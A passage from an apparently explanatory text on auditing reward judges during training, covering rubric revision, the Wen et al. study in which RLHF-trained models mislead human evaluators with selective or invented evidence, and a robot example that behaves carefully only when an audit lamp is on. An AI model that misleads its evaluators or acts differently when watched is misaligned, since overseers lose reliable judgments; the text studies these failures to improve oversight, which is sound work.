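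*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) revises criteria between stages of training, using the policy's latest answers. It addresses what Fan and Yoon call vacuous credit, where a judge gives credit for a criterion although the answer lacks the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and removed the content that a criterion required. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, still gave credit in 82% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 70%.

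Clearer wording can reduce such errors. Under "considers the patient's location", an answer might earn credit for a remark about regional differences, while "asks for the patient's location" requires a question. MetaRubric accepts a new wording only if it improves agreement with a panel of reference judges on held-out answers and a separate review finds that the requirement hasn't changed. It also gives more weight to groups of criteria that the policy often fails. The training reward gives credit for a criterion only when there is evidence for it in the answer.

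On HealthBench-Hard, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 13.0% for accuracy with the full method and 10.6% when trained against fixed rubrics. A new model trained from the start on the final rubrics scored 9.0%. The researchers suggest that the revisions worked because they matched the errors the policy was making at each stage. Each setting had only one training run, so chance may explain some of the difference. Still, a rubric that passed its tests with one policy may work less well for another.

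### What a search can't measure

Suppose the engineers write a program that searches the simulator for rollouts the rule accepts and the manager rejects. It finds an overhanging box in 30 of 50 searches. These rollouts prove that the rule has a fault, but the program's 60% success rate doesn't measure how often the robot leaves a box overhanging. The base policy makes this mistake on 1% of its rollouts, and a trained policy might make it on 5%, 22% or none.

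A search that finds nothing doesn't give an upper limit either. RubricArmor may stop because the attacking model can't produce new attacks, because the judge has missed a defect, or because no proposed revision has passed review. A trained policy can still find something the search missed.

The examples are valuable for refining the rule, but the engineers have to keep them out of the audit sample. If a program can detect a known fault, the engineers can measure it without asking the manager. For example, a program that checks the box's position could count overhanging boxes in 100,000 rollouts of every new policy. The random audit is still needed for faults that nobody has thought to count.

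### When training misleads the judges

So far the manager's judgments have been the standard for everything else, but training can produce rollouts that people misjudge more often. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two language models of about 7 billion parameters, small by current standards.

One model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The 35 evaluators for this task had three minutes to decide which option was right. A second model wrote programs, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to test each one. Neither group was told whether an answer came from before or after training. The correct labels came from people without time limits for the reading task and from a full set of tests for the programs.

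Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but evaluators approved their answers between 6 and 14 percentage points more often. Their own error rates also rose:

| Task and source of the training reward | Evaluators' errors before training | Evaluators' errors after training | Increase in approval of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 24.1 points |
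| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 18.3 points |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss. The trained model learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. In the programming task, its incorrect programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests evaluators wrote.

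The conditions made such errors likely. Three minutes is very little time to check a long passage, and the evaluators were already wrong about 40% of the time before training. For programming, the researchers chose a reward that imitated the evaluators' habit of running a few simple tests, so an incorrect program that earned a high reward was also likely to fool the evaluators. The results show that training can make human judgment worse, but the size of the effect could be quite different on other tasks or with larger models.

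Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activations. In earlier work, it had been almost perfect at recognizing flaws that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, but it did no better than chance on the misleading answers that arose from ordinary training. The engineers should therefore be careful about testing an audit only with faults they planted themselves.

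Later studies find related weaknesses in automatic judges. *R-Align* (2026) found that reward models that explain their choices often made correct choices with unsound explanations. On three benchmarks, the rate of this "spurious correctness" was 37% to 62% for one model and 20% to 40% for another. The paper suggests that a policy can learn to exploit the superficial features behind these choices. The deletion test in MetaRubric raises a similar concern, since a judge that doesn't depend on the required content gives a policy little extra reward for including it.

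A manager can also be right for the wrong reason. Suppose she approves rollouts that end with a neatly parked robot, because neat parking and careful driving have always gone together. Her verdicts would be accurate for the base policy but not for a robot that has learned to park neatly without driving carefully. Asking her for a short reason with each verdict could reveal this before training does.

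Some judgments have no stable reason behind them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, identical content received ratings across the entire scale. The paper recommends asking people to judge the same items again and randomizing the order. The manager could judge 30 rollouts twice, a week apart, to see how consistent her judgments are.

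### Rollouts in a test and rollouts in use

Even perfect judgments apply only to the conditions in which the engineers collected the rollouts. A simulator may have cleaner floors, better lighting and fewer unusual boxes than the warehouse. Workers may also behave differently once they get used to the robot, for example by standing closer to it.

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, measured the effect of such differences on reward models. Models trained on text that a language model had rewritten in formal language ranked 63% to 71% of ordinary internet answers correctly, compared with 67% to 77% for models trained on ordinary answers. The loss was much larger for a reward model trained on short fragments of arguments and tested on whole student essays. Its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with human scores, compared with 0.86 for a model trained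 on essays.

The paper gives an upper limit on the error in the new setting, equal to the error in the old setting plus a term proportional to the distance between the two sets of answers. Like the sensitivity bounds for robot policies, this limit can't account for a small change that reverses people's judgment, such as moving a box just over the line.

The policy can also behave differently in a test whenever its inputs distinguish the test from normal use. For example, if a bright camera lamp is on only during audits, and bad rollouts lose reward only when the lamp is on, training can produce a robot that drives carefully under the lamp and carelessly without it, even if the robot has no concept of being tested.

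The engineers can reduce both problems by recording every trip in the same way during normal use and choosing which trips to audit only after the trips are over. The robot then gets no signal during a trip about whether the manager will see the recording. A random sample from one month gives a valid bound for that month's trips, but the bound doesn't cover a later month with different boxes or traffic.

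### When the judge's error depends on the policy

Suppose the manager missed some overhanging boxes that a second camera would show. The 7.6% limit then still holds for her recorded verdicts but not for her intent, because her errors can add to the rule's errors.

To correct for this, the engineers have to measure her error rate on the trained policy's rollouts. Using an old rate can produce a large error, as an example with the reading study's figures shows. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and evaluators approve 80% of the correct answers and 41% of the wrong ones. They approve 60.5% in total, and the true 50% can be calculated from that total and the two approval rates. If training then raises approval of wrong answers to 65.1% without making any more answers correct, evaluators approve about 72.6% in total. A correction that still uses the old 41% would give an estimate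 of 81% correct instead of the true 50%.

A few more careful judgments can replace the old value. The engineers could choose 100 of the 300 audited rollouts at random and have a colleague examine each one without a time limit, using both cameras and the load sensors. If the rule differs from the colleague's verdicts on 8 rollouts, the 95% upper limit on the rule's error is 14%. This limit is higher than the 7.6% from the manager's quick verdicts, but it measures something closer to what she wants.

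Her other 200 verdicts are still useful. The engineers can treat them like an automatic judge's verdicts and use the 100 careful ones to correct their bias with prediction-powered inference. The correction is valid here because both sets of verdicts describe the same trained policy. It doesn't remove mistakes that the careful reviewer also makes. The engineers also have to repeat the careful review after the next round of training, because the new policy may mislead the manager in a different way.
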